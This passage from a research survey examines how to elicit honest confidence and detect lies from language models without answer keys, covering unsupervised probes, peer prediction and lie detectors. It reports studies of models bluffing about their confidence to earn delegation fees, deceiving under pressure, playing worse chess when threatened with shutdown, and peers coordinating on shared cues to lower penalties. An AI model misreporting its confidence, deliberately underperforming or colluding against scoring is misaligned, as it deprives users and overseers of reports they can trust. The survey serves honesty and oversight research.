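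Training helped most on groups of questions close in difficulty to the training group. The benefit shrank as the gap in difficulty widened, and in some cases the model did worse than before training. After training on the easiest MMLU-Pro group, Qwen2.5-14B did well on nearby groups, but its performance had dropped sharply by the sixth. On grade-school math, training carried over moderately well for Qwen models but hardly at all for Llama models. Training on the hardest questions did not reliably help with easy ones either.

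These training groups contained about 1,200 questions for MMLU-Pro but only 76 for the smallest set, so some of the weak results may reflect how little a model learns from so few examples. The experiment measured accuracy and did not test whether a confidence score remains reliable on harder questions.

How hard a question was for people was a poor guide to how hard it was for models. The number of steps in a solution had a correlation of 0.49 with model difficulty on one set of math problems and −0.08 on another. A question that people can't check may therefore be easy for a model or far beyond it, and ranking questions by human difficulty won't show which.

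### Finding the truth without labels

Unsupervised elicitation uses no labels at all. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, describe contrast-consistent search (CCS), a way to train a truth probe that Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022. Researchers write each question about a claim twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and record the activations for both. They subtract the average of each group so that the probe can't simply detect the last word. The probe then gives the two versions probabilities p⁺ and p⁻, and training minimizes

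(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for contradictory claims. The second term prevents the probe from assigning 0.5 to every claim. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, two probabilities of 0.5 give 0.25, and two of 0.9 give 1.45.

CCS outperformed direct questioning of the model on ten datasets. But its loss doesn't depend on which answers are true. If the prompt includes a professor's opinion, a probe that gives 0.9 to whatever the professor believes and 0.1 to its opposite also has a loss of 0.01. Reversing all of a probe's answers leaves the loss unchanged, so CCS doesn't identify which end of its direction means "true". Canavan and colleagues used an answer key to pick the better end, which a user without known answers could not do.

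Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, developed internal coherence maximization (ICM), which searches for a set of labels that fit together. It gives each possible set a score:

score = α × (sum of the log-probabilities of each label, given all the others) − (number of contradictions)

The pretrained model supplies the probabilities, and α sets their weight. Without the second term, labelling every claim "true" could score well, because each label would be easy to predict from the rest.

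For example, the claims to be labeled might be "lying is more harmless than honesty" and "hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code", along with the reverse of each. Only one claim in each pair can be true. Labels that favor honesty and correct code fit the model's concept of harmlessness, so they are easy to predict from each other. Labels that favor honesty and hacking fit no obvious concept, so they score lower. Labels that favor lying and hacking would also form a pattern, but it conflicts with what the model has learned about the word "harmless".

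The search starts with a few random labels, typically eight. At each step it picks a claim, chooses the label the model gives the highest probability based on the other labels, and fixes any contradictions. It keeps changes that raise the score and occasionally accepts one that lowers it, to avoid getting stuck. The table compares the accuracy of models trained on ICM's labels with that of CCS probes and of models trained on other labels. The researchers used Llama 3.1 8B for math and Llama 3.1 70B for TruthfulQA and Alpaca.

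| Task | CCS | GPT-4o's labels | ICM's labels | Supplied labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging solutions to math problems (GSM8K) | 67.0% | 75.1% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| Judging answers that may repeat misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 63.0% | 81.9% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply (Alpaca) | 53.0% | 65.2% | 68.0% | 65.5% |
| Identifying which of two blog posts a man wrote | not tested | 77.0% | 79.7% | 80.5% |

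The supplied labels come from answer keys or author records, except on Alpaca, where they are the judgements of individual human annotators.

The blog result is the most relevant to ELK because human annotators were right only about 60% of the time. A model that only predicted their verdicts would probably not reach 80%. So unsupervised training can bring out information that human evaluators don't have, as the bloggers' own records confirmed here.

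*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers an explanation for such results. On this account, a coherent set of labels is one that the pretrained model can describe briefly, so the search favors patterns the model has already learned. The search uses no labels, but it relies on knowledge from pretraining, so the process as a whole is semi-supervised. The search may also favor widespread false beliefs, since these can form a coherent pattern too.

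ICM can only find concepts that are prominent in the model. Wen and colleagues tested it on pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun, and it did no better than chance at finding this arbitrary rule. They also found that ICM's labels were better for training than equally accurate labels with random mistakes, probably because ICM's mistakes fit the model's own understanding. If so, comparing the labels with the model's beliefs is unlikely to reveal the mistakes.

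In a larger test, the researchers used ICM to label 5,000 pairs of responses and trained an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, it scored as well as an assistant trained with high-quality human labels. It did better on chat and safety but worse on math and code. The scores came from a reward model based on Claude 4 Opus, so they are not an independent check.

### Three conditions that break the methods

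Canavan and colleagues argue that standard test sets make these methods look better than they are. In those sets, truth is usually the most prominent difference between examples, true and false examples are about equally common, and every question has an answer. They built tests that removed each of these advantages, using Llama 3.1 models without post-training.

| Challenge | Material | Model |
|---|---|---|
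| A prominent feature other than truth | Pairs of math solutions, one right and one wrong, with a professor's opinion, extra punctuation or a change of tense favoring one at random | 8B |
| A prominent feature other than truth | Political statements and online comments, each with two features a method could detect | 8B |
| Unbalanced training data | Math solutions with different shares of correct ones | 8B |
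| Unbalanced training data | Sequences of computer commands, of which 50%, 99% or 100% were safe | 8B and 70B |
| Questions without an answer | Math solutions mixed with political value judgements | 70B |

On the math pairs, adding a professor's opinion lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation changed it by less than 5 points for most methods, and a change of tense by less than 2. On the political statements, nearly every method tracked political leaning, whether the prompt asked for political leaning or factual correctness.

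Unbalanced training data hurt CCS only in some cases. When all the math solutions in the data were wrong, CCS did at least as well as with balanced data, which surprised the researchers. It did much worse when all the solutions were right.

The command sequences resemble a practical use, the search for rare attacks among mostly safe examples. With 99% or 100% safe training data, only one method had an AUROC above 0.75. It was a probe trained on easy labelled statements, the same kind of number comparisons that Marks and Tegmark used. With the 70-billion-parameter model, this probe reached 0.87 on the commands, an impressive transfer from "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" to malicious code. With the 8-billion-parameter model, it reached only 0.67. (The command data also has a flaw. A weaker model wrote part of 58% of the safe sequences and none of the malicious ones, so a method could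 gain by detecting the weaker model's style.)

A good method would give right and wrong math solutions very different scores and place all political judgements, which have no correct answer, in between. Canavan and colleagues combined the two sets of scores in equal parts and measured what share of the total variance came from variation within the math scores. This share is 100% if every political score equals the average math score, and 50% if the two sets have the same distribution.

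No method that relied on easy labels or no labels reached 60% on this measure, although some methods separated right from wrong math solutions with an AUROC above 0.8. If the two sets have the same average, a value below 60% means that the political scores varied at least 82% as widely as the math scores. The methods therefore assigned about as much confidence to value judgements as to math. A probe trained with labels for both sets, including a target of 0.5 for the political judgements, did much better. The activations contained the information, but the researchers needed labels from the task itself to extract it.

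They also tested two possible remedies. The first, ensembling, combined up to 256 probes in the hope that at least some tracked truth. The researchers weighted the probes by their agreement with one another or by their success on the number comparisons. The second remedy trained a probe on unlabelled hard examples and labelled easy ones together.

Only ensembles of probes based on the main directions of variation in the activations followed factual correctness over political leaning when that was the goal. But neither remedy worked reliably. On the command sequences with few or no attacks in the training data, none of the combined methods matched the simple probe trained on number comparisons, which scored 0.87.

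These results come from older models that gave verdicts without reasoning first, and ICM was not among the methods tested. Canavan and colleagues used a related method that takes less compute and repeatedly relabels examples using the model's own earlier labels. Current models might do better. The more lasting problem is that the researchers found these failures with answer keys, and a user without one would have seen only confident scores.

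### Tests that reach past the checkable questions

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that nobody can directly measure whether performance carries over to a task unless they can judge performance on that task. The alternatives they see are to develop a theory of generalization good enough to predict the result or to find better ways to check hard tasks. No such theory exists yet, so most of the available evidence comes from questions that can be checked later, by other people, or with more resources.

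The first kind includes questions that will be answered later. In the 1840s, astronomers calculated the position of an unseen planet from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and in September 1846 Johann Galle found Neptune about one degree from the predicted position. Researchers can test a model's confidence the same way by recording it before the outcome and scoring it afterward, as Sarfati and colleagues did with news forecasts. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using research problems solved after a model's training data ends, because the model can't have read the answers.

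Evidence from resolved questions is strongest when those questions are typical of the unresolved ones. They may not be, since a forecast about next month's election resolves quickly, while one about the effects of a new institution may never resolve. Waiting for the outcome can also be dangerous. If developers wrongly conclude that a powerful AI system is safe, they may discover the mistake through the harm the system does after deployment.

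Experts can check a sample of a model's answers to estimate the error rate among others that they could settle but haven't checked. Suppose a model gives 1,000 high-confidence answers to hard questions. With enough time, experts could settle 700 of them, and a large random sample from those 700 shows an error rate of 2%. This result supports relying on the rest of the 700. If the 2% rate holds for all 700, the error rate for all 1,000 answers could be anywhere from 1.4% to 31.4%, depending on how many of the 300 that nobody can settle are wrong. Narrowing that range requires assuming that the 300 resemble the 700, and the experts' inability to settle them is a reason to doubt it.

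Tests of increasing difficulty could show how quickly a signal deteriorates. If AUROC falls with each level, it would be unwise to expect it to recover beyond the hardest level tested. A constant AUROC would offer only limited reassurance, because an evaluation simulator would show no decline until its evaluator started making mistakes. In the vault example, accuracy would stay at 100% as the burglaries became more elaborate, then collapse at the first one that fooled the viewers.

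A better test would use different evaluators for training and grading. Bowkis and colleagues propose tasks that experts can judge but non-experts can't. Researchers could train a model on non-experts' labels, using only questions simple enough for them to get right, and then have experts grade its answers to harder ones. A model that had learned to simulate the non-experts would fail where they would be wrong. Passing would be evidence that the model wasn't simulating those non-experts, but it could still be simulating the experts who graded the test.

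Harris and colleagues tried a small version of this idea. Their model judged whether a user's answer to a simple addition problem was right, and simulated evaluators scored its response. When the user was wrong, the model earned 1 point for pointing out the mistake and between 0.5 and 1.5 points for agreeing, depending on the evaluator. The prompt included a label for how suggestible the evaluator was. After training, the researchers gave the model a label for an evaluator stricter than any it had trained with, one that gave no points for agreeing with a mistake.

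The model wrongly agreed in 21.6% of cases, compared with 47.9% after training without labels, and its accuracy rose from 51.5% to 73.8%. But only six of nine training runs produced a model that followed the labels well. The extrapolation was also fairly short, because about half the range of training evaluators (those with s below 1) already rewarded correcting the user more than agreeing.

In a second experiment, the researchers trained a model on politically slanted text with labels that named the slant, then asked it for unbiased writing. Its responses were even-handed 64.8% of the time, compared with 49.8% without labels. The figure was 82.0% before any training on slanted text.

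Passing several tests is better evidence than passing one, but only to the extent that the tests could fail separately. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that each suggest an AI system is safe and all rest on the same theory of how such systems behave. If the theory is wrong, all ten can be wrong. Tests of a confidence signal can also share a weakness. If the same experts wrote the answer keys for ten tests, a model that had learned to predict those experts would pass all ten.

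## What happens when a model gains by misreporting its confidence?

A model misreports strategically when it has an accurate estimate of how likely it is to be right but states a different one because doing so serves a goal. This differs from cases where its stated confidence misleads because it learned the wrong thing or has no good estimate to report. A coding assistant has a reason to misreport if its training rewarded getting users to give it tasks, since users are more likely to do so when it sounds sure. Ordinary calibration tests can miss this because a model usually gains nothing by misreporting in them.

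### A scoring rule needs an outcome

Training with the Brier score gives a model a reason to be honest, because stating any confidence q other than the true chance p that its answer is right raises its average penalty by (q − p)². But *Collective Revelation*, a paper on eliciting truthful predictions from groups, points out that scoring rules rely on someone observing the outcome. If nobody checks whether the answer was right, nobody can calculate the penalty, so the model can state 100% confidence without being penalized.

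The incentive to report confidence honestly can fail even when some answers are checked. Suppose a user accepts every answer rated at 80% or more, and the model gains from each acceptance. For an answer with a 50% chance of being right, stating 80% instead of 50% raises the average squared-error penalty by (0.8 − 0.5)² = 0.09. If someone checks only one answer in ten, the expected increase falls to 0.009, and the model benefits from misreporting whenever its gain from acceptance is larger. Developers can compensate by multiplying the penalty on checked answers by ten, provided the model can't tell which answers they will check. This doesn't work for questions that nobody can check, because the penalty never applies.

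Misreporting can also go undetected because users often learn whether an answer was right only if they act on it. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) cites earlier work in which guarantees of truthful reporting fail because the outcome depends on the user's decision, or because the forecaster has a stake in that decision. A model optimized only to avoid penalties could report 10% confidence in every answer, since users would then not act on its answers and so would not score them.

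### The Confidence Game

Arghal and colleagues study a user who has a task in each of two rounds. The user can do the task, which always works, or pay a fee to an AI agent, which may fail. Before the user decides, the agent privately learns whether the task is easy or hard for it and reports high or low confidence. An honest agent reports what it learned, and a strategic agent reports whatever earns it the most in fees. The user doesn't know which type the agent is, pays the fee even if the agent fails, and sees a result only after delegating.

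Suppose a completed task is worth 10 to the user, doing it takes the user effort worth 6, and the agent charges a fee of 2 whether or not it succeeds. Users who do the task themselves gain 10 − 6 = 4. Users who delegate it gain 10p − 2 on average, where p is the agent's chance of success, so p must be at least 0.6 for delegating to match that. The agent succeeds on 90% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones, and half of all tasks are easy. If the agent reported its confidence truthfully, users would delegate the easy tasks and do the hard ones themselves.

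Now suppose strategic agents report high confidence on every task. If half of agents are honest, 100 tasks produce 75 high reports, 50 for easy tasks and 25 for hard ones. The chance of success after a high report is (50 × 0.9 + 25 × 0.2)/75, or 0.67, so the user still delegates. If no agents are honest, all 100 tasks get a high report, the chance of success falls to 0.55, and the user does better without the agent.

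| Share of honest agents | Chance of success after a high report | User's best response to a high report | User's average payoff per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.90 | delegate | 5.5 |
| 50% | 0.67 | delegate | 4.5 |
| 25% | 0.60 | either | 4.0 |
| 0% | 0.55 | do the task | 4.0 |

These payoffs are for a user who knows the share of honest agents. A user who believed every report when no agents were honest would delegate every task and get 3.5 on average, less than the 4 available without an agent.

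Arghal and colleagues prove that honest reporting by strategic agents is not an equilibrium, meaning that an agent can gain by misreporting even if nobody else changes their behavior. Suppose all agents report truthfully and the user expects this. When an agent reports high confidence and then fails, the user blames bad luck, because one easy task in ten fails anyway. A strategic agent can therefore report high confidence on a hard task, collect the fee and keep its reputation, although it will fail 80% of the time.

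Once the user expects some bluffing, failures do damage an agent's reputation. If half of agents are honest, all are equally able, and strategic agents always bluff, one failure after a high report lowers the chance that the agent is honest from 50% to 10%. High reports stop being useful below 25%, so the agent loses its next fee. Bluffing on a hard task therefore earns 2 now and costs an average of 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 later, so an agent that values both rounds equally still gains.

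An agent that gave the second round three times as much weight as the first would bluff less but not stop. If it stopped, the user would again blame failures on bad luck, and bluffing would again do no harm to the agent's reputation. In this example, the agent bluffs on a quarter of its hard tasks, which leaves a user who has seen one failure indifferent about trusting it again. If an agent's reputation is strong enough that the user would still trust it after a failure, it bluffs every time.

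The result depends on how the user pays. If the agent received its fee of 2 only for a success and had to pay 1 for a failure, it would on average lose 0.4 by bluffing on a hard task and earn 1.7 on an easy one. Honest reporting would then be the best strategy even in a single round. But the user would need to know whether the agent had succeeded, which might require running tests for a coding task and might be impossible for a research plan.

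### One model's behavior in the game

Arghal and colleagues gave the agent's role to gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. In the prompt, they told the model that it was "strategic" and highly able, that it would earn 0.10 whenever the user delegated and nothing otherwise, and that it should maximize its total payoff over the two rounds. They also gave the model its true chance of success on the current task, either 85% or 15%, so that poor calibration could not explain a false report.

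The model claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail, and on 98% of the tasks it would probably complete. These figures come from 3,999 valid replies, covering 100 combinations of user beliefs and weights on the two rounds.

The prompt nearly asked the model to misreport. It stated that a strategic agent's signal "need not match its true probability", and the only goal it gave was to earn more. The experiment therefore shows that the model will misreport for a stated gain, but not that commercial assistants do so to earn money for their developers. The bluffing rate ranged from 56% to 86% across five wordings of the prompt, and the main results use the wording with the lowest rate.

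The model still bluffed less often than it should have to maximize its earnings. Where the theory predicts a bluff on every hard task, it bluffed on 72% of them. When the user was certain to act on a high report, the model put the chance of that at only 68% on average. Its choices were otherwise consistent with the payoffs it said it expected, so a model that predicted its users' actions more accurately might bluff more.

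The researchers then calculated that this behavior would cause a user who took the reports at face value to lose 68% of the gains from delegating to honest agents. About 71% of that loss comes from information that the reports no longer contain, so distrusting the reports would not recover it. A user who knew how often the model bluffed could avoid the rest. The calculation involved no human participants and assumes that the user is perfectly rational apart from the misplaced trust.

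In a second experiment, the model estimated its own chance of success. It answered multiple-choice math questions twice, once when simply asked for its confidence and once as an agent in the game. The table covers 1,088 pairs of answers to 478 different questions.

| | Asked plainly | Asked in the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average stated confidence | 82.2% | 85.8% |
| Accuracy | 72.6% | 66.5% |
| Overconfidence | 10 points | 19 points |
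| Difference in average confidence between right and wrong answers | 28.5 points | 13.9 points |
| Accuracy of answers rated 90% or higher | 86.8% | 74.0% |

Overconfidence doubled, but nearly two thirds of the increase came from lower accuracy rather than higher stated confidence. The researchers tried several changes to the prompt but could not explain why accuracy fell.

The smaller difference in confidence between right and wrong answers is better evidence of misreporting, and it matters more to users. The invented Model C was badly overconfident, but a reviewer could still use its scores to decide what to check first. A strategic model reports as much confidence in its weak answers as in its strong ones, so the reviewer can't use its scores this way. In the game, 56% of the model's ratings were exactly 100%.

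### Belief and commitment

A single confidence rating can combine how likely a model considers an answer to be true with how firmly it would defend that answer. In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) asked the model to rate the two separately from 0 to 1, as "belief" (how likely its answer was to be correct) and "commitment" (how firmly it could defend the answer if challenged, whether or not it was true).

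The study tested Qwen3-32B, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4.7-Flash on three sets of scenarios. Some prompts asked for a false answer. Others did not, but many scenarios put pressure on the model, for example through a conflict of interest. A monitoring model read the reasoning and the answer, but not the ratings, and judged whether the response was deceptive. When the prompt did not ask for a false answer, the monitor flagged between 11% and 57% of responses on one of the pressured sets and between 8% and 27% on the other.

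When the prompt asked for a false answer, the models' average belief in their deceptive answers was only 0.05 to 0.12. Their commitment to those answers was higher but still moderate, at 0.21 to 0.52. On one set of scenarios, when the prompt also told the model to report the highest confidence it could justify, Qwen's commitment rose from 0.44 to 0.85, while its belief fell slightly, from 0.07 to 0.05.

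The pattern was weaker but still present when the models deceived without being asked to. With a neutral prompt, Qwen and GLM rated their deceptive answers 0.22 to 0.49 lower on belief than their other answers, but only 0.02 to 0.18 lower on commitment. When the same models rated the answers again in a new conversation, they still gave the deceptive ones lower belief ratings, averaging 0.16 to 0.56, compared with 0.77 to 0.81 for the others.

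Readers seem to respond more to an answer's commitment. Student volunteers compared pairs of deceptive answers without seeing the ratings, and in 78% of comparisons they said they would be more likely to follow the one rated higher in commitment. The answers also differed in other ways, so this doesn't prove that the firmer tone persuaded the students.

Low stated belief also helped detect deception, with an AUROC of up to 0.99 when the data included answers that the models had been told to falsify. That figure mixes answers to different prompts, so differences between the prompts may account for part of it. When models deceived without being told to, AUROC reached 0.89. In the main comparison, Qwen scored 0.88 and 0.86 on the two pressured sets, while GLM scored 0.72 and 0.83. Commitment was a weaker signal, at 0.73 and 0.72 for Qwen. But some models that researchers had trained to answer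 falsely reported high belief in their false answers.

None of the models in these tests stood to gain by stating a high belief. If an overseer began to reject answers with low stated belief, a model that benefited from acceptance would have the same reason to state a higher belief as the agent in the Confidence Game. The closest test of this in these experiments was the instruction to report the highest justifiable confidence, which changed average belief by at most 0.035. The small change is encouraging, but an instruction in one prompt is a much weaker pressure than a reward repeated throughout training.

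### Paying for reports without checking answers

If nobody can check the answers, developers could score the reports against each other. Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser described such a method in 2005 and called it peer prediction.

Suppose two models judge whether a research plan is sound. Half of all plans are sound, and each model judges 80% of them correctly, with independent mistakes. If one model judges a plan sound, the probability that the other does too is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If it judges the plan unsound, the probability that the other judges it sound is 0.32. The method converts each model's report into the corresponding forecast that the other will report "sound", then penalizes the forecast by its squared error (the Brier score). The average penalty is 0.22 for an honest report and 0.35 for a dishonest one. Each model therefore gets a lower average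 penalty by reporting honestly, as long as the other does too, and nobody has to evaluate the plan.

Whoever runs this method has to know how common sound plans are and how often the models are right. The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec published in 2004, avoids this by asking each respondent for an answer and a prediction of how the others will answer. Part of the payment depends on the accuracy of the prediction. The rest is

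log(share of respondents who gave this answer / share the group predicted)

where the predicted share is a geometric mean. If 60% answer "true" and everyone predicted 50%, "true" earns 0.18 and "false" earns −0.22. People tend to treat their own view as a sign that others share it, so they expect their honest answer to be more common than the group predicts. The method even works for matters of taste, such as whether someone prefers red or white wine, the example in *Collective Revelation*.

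*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) used this payment as a training reward. It treated 64 answers from a single model, SmolLM3-3B, to the same true-or-false question as the respondents, and the prompt included a user's opinion. Before training, adding the opinion to the prompt changed the model's answer on 23% of test questions. After training, it changed the answer on only 4%, and the model's accuracy on prompts with the opinion rose from 80% to 93%. Training on the correct answers did about as well.

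This is good evidence that a reward without an answer key can reduce one kind of misreporting, although it comes from 100 test questions and one training run. It is less clear that the guarantee of honesty caused the reduction. A related method with a similar guarantee did not reduce sycophancy, but another that gives extra reward for rarer answers did. Mytsyk and colleagues suspect that this extra reward causes the effect.

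Their theory assumes that the 64 answers are independent samples of what the model believes. That is reasonable for repeated answers from one model, but it means the reward depends on the model's belief rather than the truth. If all 64 answers agree and every prediction is fully confident, every answer gets zero reward and training has no effect, even if the shared answer is wrong. A model that reversed every honest answer would also earn the same reward as an honest one. The researchers rely on the model starting out mostly honest, because any mixture of the two strategies earns less than either one alone.

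Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, compared the answers of several participants. A separate "expert" model estimates the probability of one participant's answer, then estimates it again after reading another's. The second participant earns

log P(first answer, given the second) − log P(first answer)

A well-informed participant can help predict what others will say, including their mistakes, so each answer is scored by how much it improves those predictions. An answer that doubles the probability assigned to what another participant said scores 0.69. If everyone starts with the same expectations, honest and informative answers form an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives higher scores. A similar result holds approximately for large groups with varied expectations.

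The expert can be very weak. Qiu and colleagues first trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to deceive, which lowered its accuracy. Training on peer-prediction scores then recovered most of the loss, although the expert had only 135 million parameters. Ordinary judge models did worse than guessing when judging deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the size difference was more than 100-fold.

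However, only one of the four participants in the training experiment had instructions to deceive. The theorems also cover only a participant who deceives alone, and the researchers leave collusion as an open problem.

### Peers that share errors

Language models often make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found a similar problem with rough numerical estimates, where the errors of 15 small models had an average correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 on measures less sensitive to extreme values.

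*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier research. Forecasts somewhat exaggerate how much models share errors, because when an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction. But choosing models from different companies may not reduce shared errors much. Hossain and colleagues found that judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same one. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reports that more accurate models tend to share more of their errors.

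Shared errors don't necessarily remove the incentive to be honest, but they do weaken the connection between honest answers and true ones. A model with a common misconception will expect its peers to have it too, and can earn a reward by stating it. Suppose 80 of 100 respondents name the wrong boxer and 20 name the right one, and everyone had predicted a split of 70 to 30. Under Prelec's method, the wrong name scores 0.13 and the right one scores −0.41.

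Comparing people's answers with their predictions of others' answers can still reveal the truth if the people who know it also expect others to be wrong. Suppose 60% of a group say that the capital of Australia is Sydney and 40% say Canberra. The people who know that it is Canberra expect many others to say Sydney, so the group's average prediction might be 75% for Sydney and 25% for Canberra. The "surprisingly popular" rule, which Prelec and others proposed in 2017, picks Canberra because more people chose it than the group predicted.

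*Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) tested this rule on five open-weight models with between 4 billion and 235 billion parameters. On a small set of yes-or-no questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult expert-level test, the surprisingly popular answer was wrong 80% of the time. On the other question sets, the rule did about as well as chance. The models were better at predicting each other's answers than at identifying the true ones, and they seldom included an informed minority that expected the majority to be wrong. These results are compatible with the reduction in sycophancy, because the experiments tested a way of choosing answers, not whether rewarding surprising answers makes models more honest.

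*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) finds that agreement between different models can select reasoning answers better than a model trained to score each step, and that it works best when the models' errors have little in common. But no measure of agreement can detect cases where every model gives the same wrong answer, so the method's error rate can't fall below the chance of that happening.

Models can also agree for reasons unrelated to the question. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues showed models strings of 32 random characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D. There was no right answer, yet agreement between some pairs of models reached 0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

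A shared tendency like this can lead to lower penalties than honesty. In the example with the research plans, suppose both models report "sound" whenever a plan is long, and half of the plans are long. The models now always agree, so the average penalty falls from 0.22 to 0.10. If one model returned to honest judgement while the other continued, the honest model's penalty would rise to 0.28, assuming length is unrelated to soundness. The theorems behind the two training methods don't cover this case, because they allow for participants disguising their own answers but not for participants coordinating on an outside cue. Someone who evaluated a few of the plans could notice the problem, but the models would appear to have improved if judged by their scores alone.

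## Can lies be detected by asking the model or reading its activations?

An overseer who can't check a model's answers might still be able to check whether the model is being honest. If a model gives an answer that it represents as false, its reply to a follow-up question or its activations could reveal the mismatch, even if the overseer doesn't know the right answer. In the last section, models gave low belief ratings to their own deceptive answers, which suggests that such a signal sometimes exists.

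A lie is an assertion that the model represents as false, so even a perfect lie detector would miss sincere mistakes. Researchers need reliably labeled examples to build or test a detector. An answer key alone can't provide those labels, because it shows whether a statement is false but not whether the model represented it as false.

### Why lies are hard to label

Researchers usually ask a model a question neutrally, ask again in a situation that encourages lying, and look for a changed answer. Liars' Bench, a collection of honest and lying replies that Kretschmar and colleagues published in 2025, follows this approach. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) describes one of the benchmark's settings, where a reply is a lie if the researchers told the model to deceive and it gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise gets right.

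*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) gives three reasons why a changed answer may not be deliberate deception. The first is that it may be a reflex. Researchers can fine-tune a model to answer wrongly whenever the user's name is Alice, but the model has probably learned a response to the name rather than a plan to mislead Alice. Smith and colleagues mainly want to detect strategic deception, in which a system acts to influence someone else's beliefs, as a poker player does when bluffing.

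A model may also say something false because it is playing a role. One prompt in MASK, a test of honesty, casts the model as a secret service agent whom the President asks about a possible security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that everything was secure, but it described the agent's posture and gaze, as if it were writing a story. It is unclear whether Gemini was lying or only playing a part, like an actor who speaks false lines on stage.

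Finally, the prompt may change what the model represents as true. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they had great difficulty getting Gemini to stop identifying as Qwen. If the prompt changed what Gemini represented as true about itself, then "I am Qwen" was a mistake rather than a lie.

If researchers labelled all statements the model knew were false, they wouldn't have to establish its motive. But they would still have to know what the model represented as true when it answered. They can't rely on asking it, because a model that is keeping up a lie may also lie about what it represented as true.

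Models trained to lie raise the same difficulty. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) point out that a model trained to say the sky is green may have come to believe it or learned the sentence by rote. They surveyed seven families of such models and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding.

For their own tests, Cooney and colleagues trained models that state the hidden belief in their written reasoning. One model denies knowing the user's gender, but when the user asks it to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it uses the feminine form of the verb. A belief stated in the reasoning is much better evidence of a hidden belief than a changed answer, but relying on it limits the test to lies that researchers can already detect in some other way.

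### Asking whether the model lied

*Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Anthropic and its fellowship program, is the most extensive test of follow-up questions. The researchers collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight families of models in 12 settings. In one setting, the prompt told a model playing chess that its developers would shut it down if its rating rose above 1,200, and the model then chose a worse move. In others, models agreed with a user's mistake, contradicted a fact they had stated correctly before, or gave a company's cover story for a product recall.

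The first labels came from simple signs, such as a drop in performance under pressure. GPT-5 then reviewed the cases with full information about the correct answers, and about 25% of the labels changed. Many of the changes concerned sycophancy, because adding a user's opinion to a prompt sometimes changes a model's answer at random, in either direction. GPT-5's verdicts are also uncertain. They matched a human annotator's in 60% to 100% of cases, depending on the category, in samples of ten or fewer.

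Label errors on this scale can make a good detector look poor or a bad one look useful. Suppose half of a set of answers are lies and a random 25% of the labels are wrong. A detector that classified every answer correctly would have an AUROC of only 0.75 against those labels.

Hopkins and colleagues used the revised labels to fine-tune Gemma 3 models to answer yes or no when asked whether they had lied. They trained on half the types of lie and tested on the other half. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types used in training, but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on new types, barely better than asking without any training. Most of the improvement came within the first 400 examples, and neither longer training nor a wider mix of lies eliminated the difference between trained and new types.

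A much larger model, Qwen3-235B, did far better without fine-tuning. With simple prompts, its AUROC was 0.98 to 0.99, while Gemma 3 27B ranged from 0.46 to 0.80 and smaller models were close to chance. This is the best result from asking a model, but it needs caution. Three of the four prompts contained the definitions of lying that GPT-5 had used to assign the labels, so the score may partly reflect agreement between two capable models applying the same rules. The conversation also sometimes made the lie easy to guess. For example, when a chess program is described as facing shutdown for playing well, a reader has reason to suspect its bad moves.

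Models of every size did better when asked whether "the AI in this conversation" had lied than when asked "Did you lie?" Hopkins and colleagues suggest that a model playing a role tries to stay in character, and that it can answer a question about someone else without breaking character. However, the basic first-person prompt asked for a single letter, while the third-person prompt asked for a written analysis and a score from 1 to 100, which gives a model more room to reason and to rank cases.

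Other evidence suggests that the pronoun "you" does matter. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models to predict how often they would misbehave in nine kinds of test. The models predicted less harmful behavior for themselves than for AI agents in general. Both sets of predictions were equally good guides to the models' own behavior, so asking about "you" biased the answers without adding detectable information.

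### What the fine-tuned detectors may have learned

Hopkins and colleagues offer three explanations for the failure on new types of lie, two of which come from Smith and colleagues.

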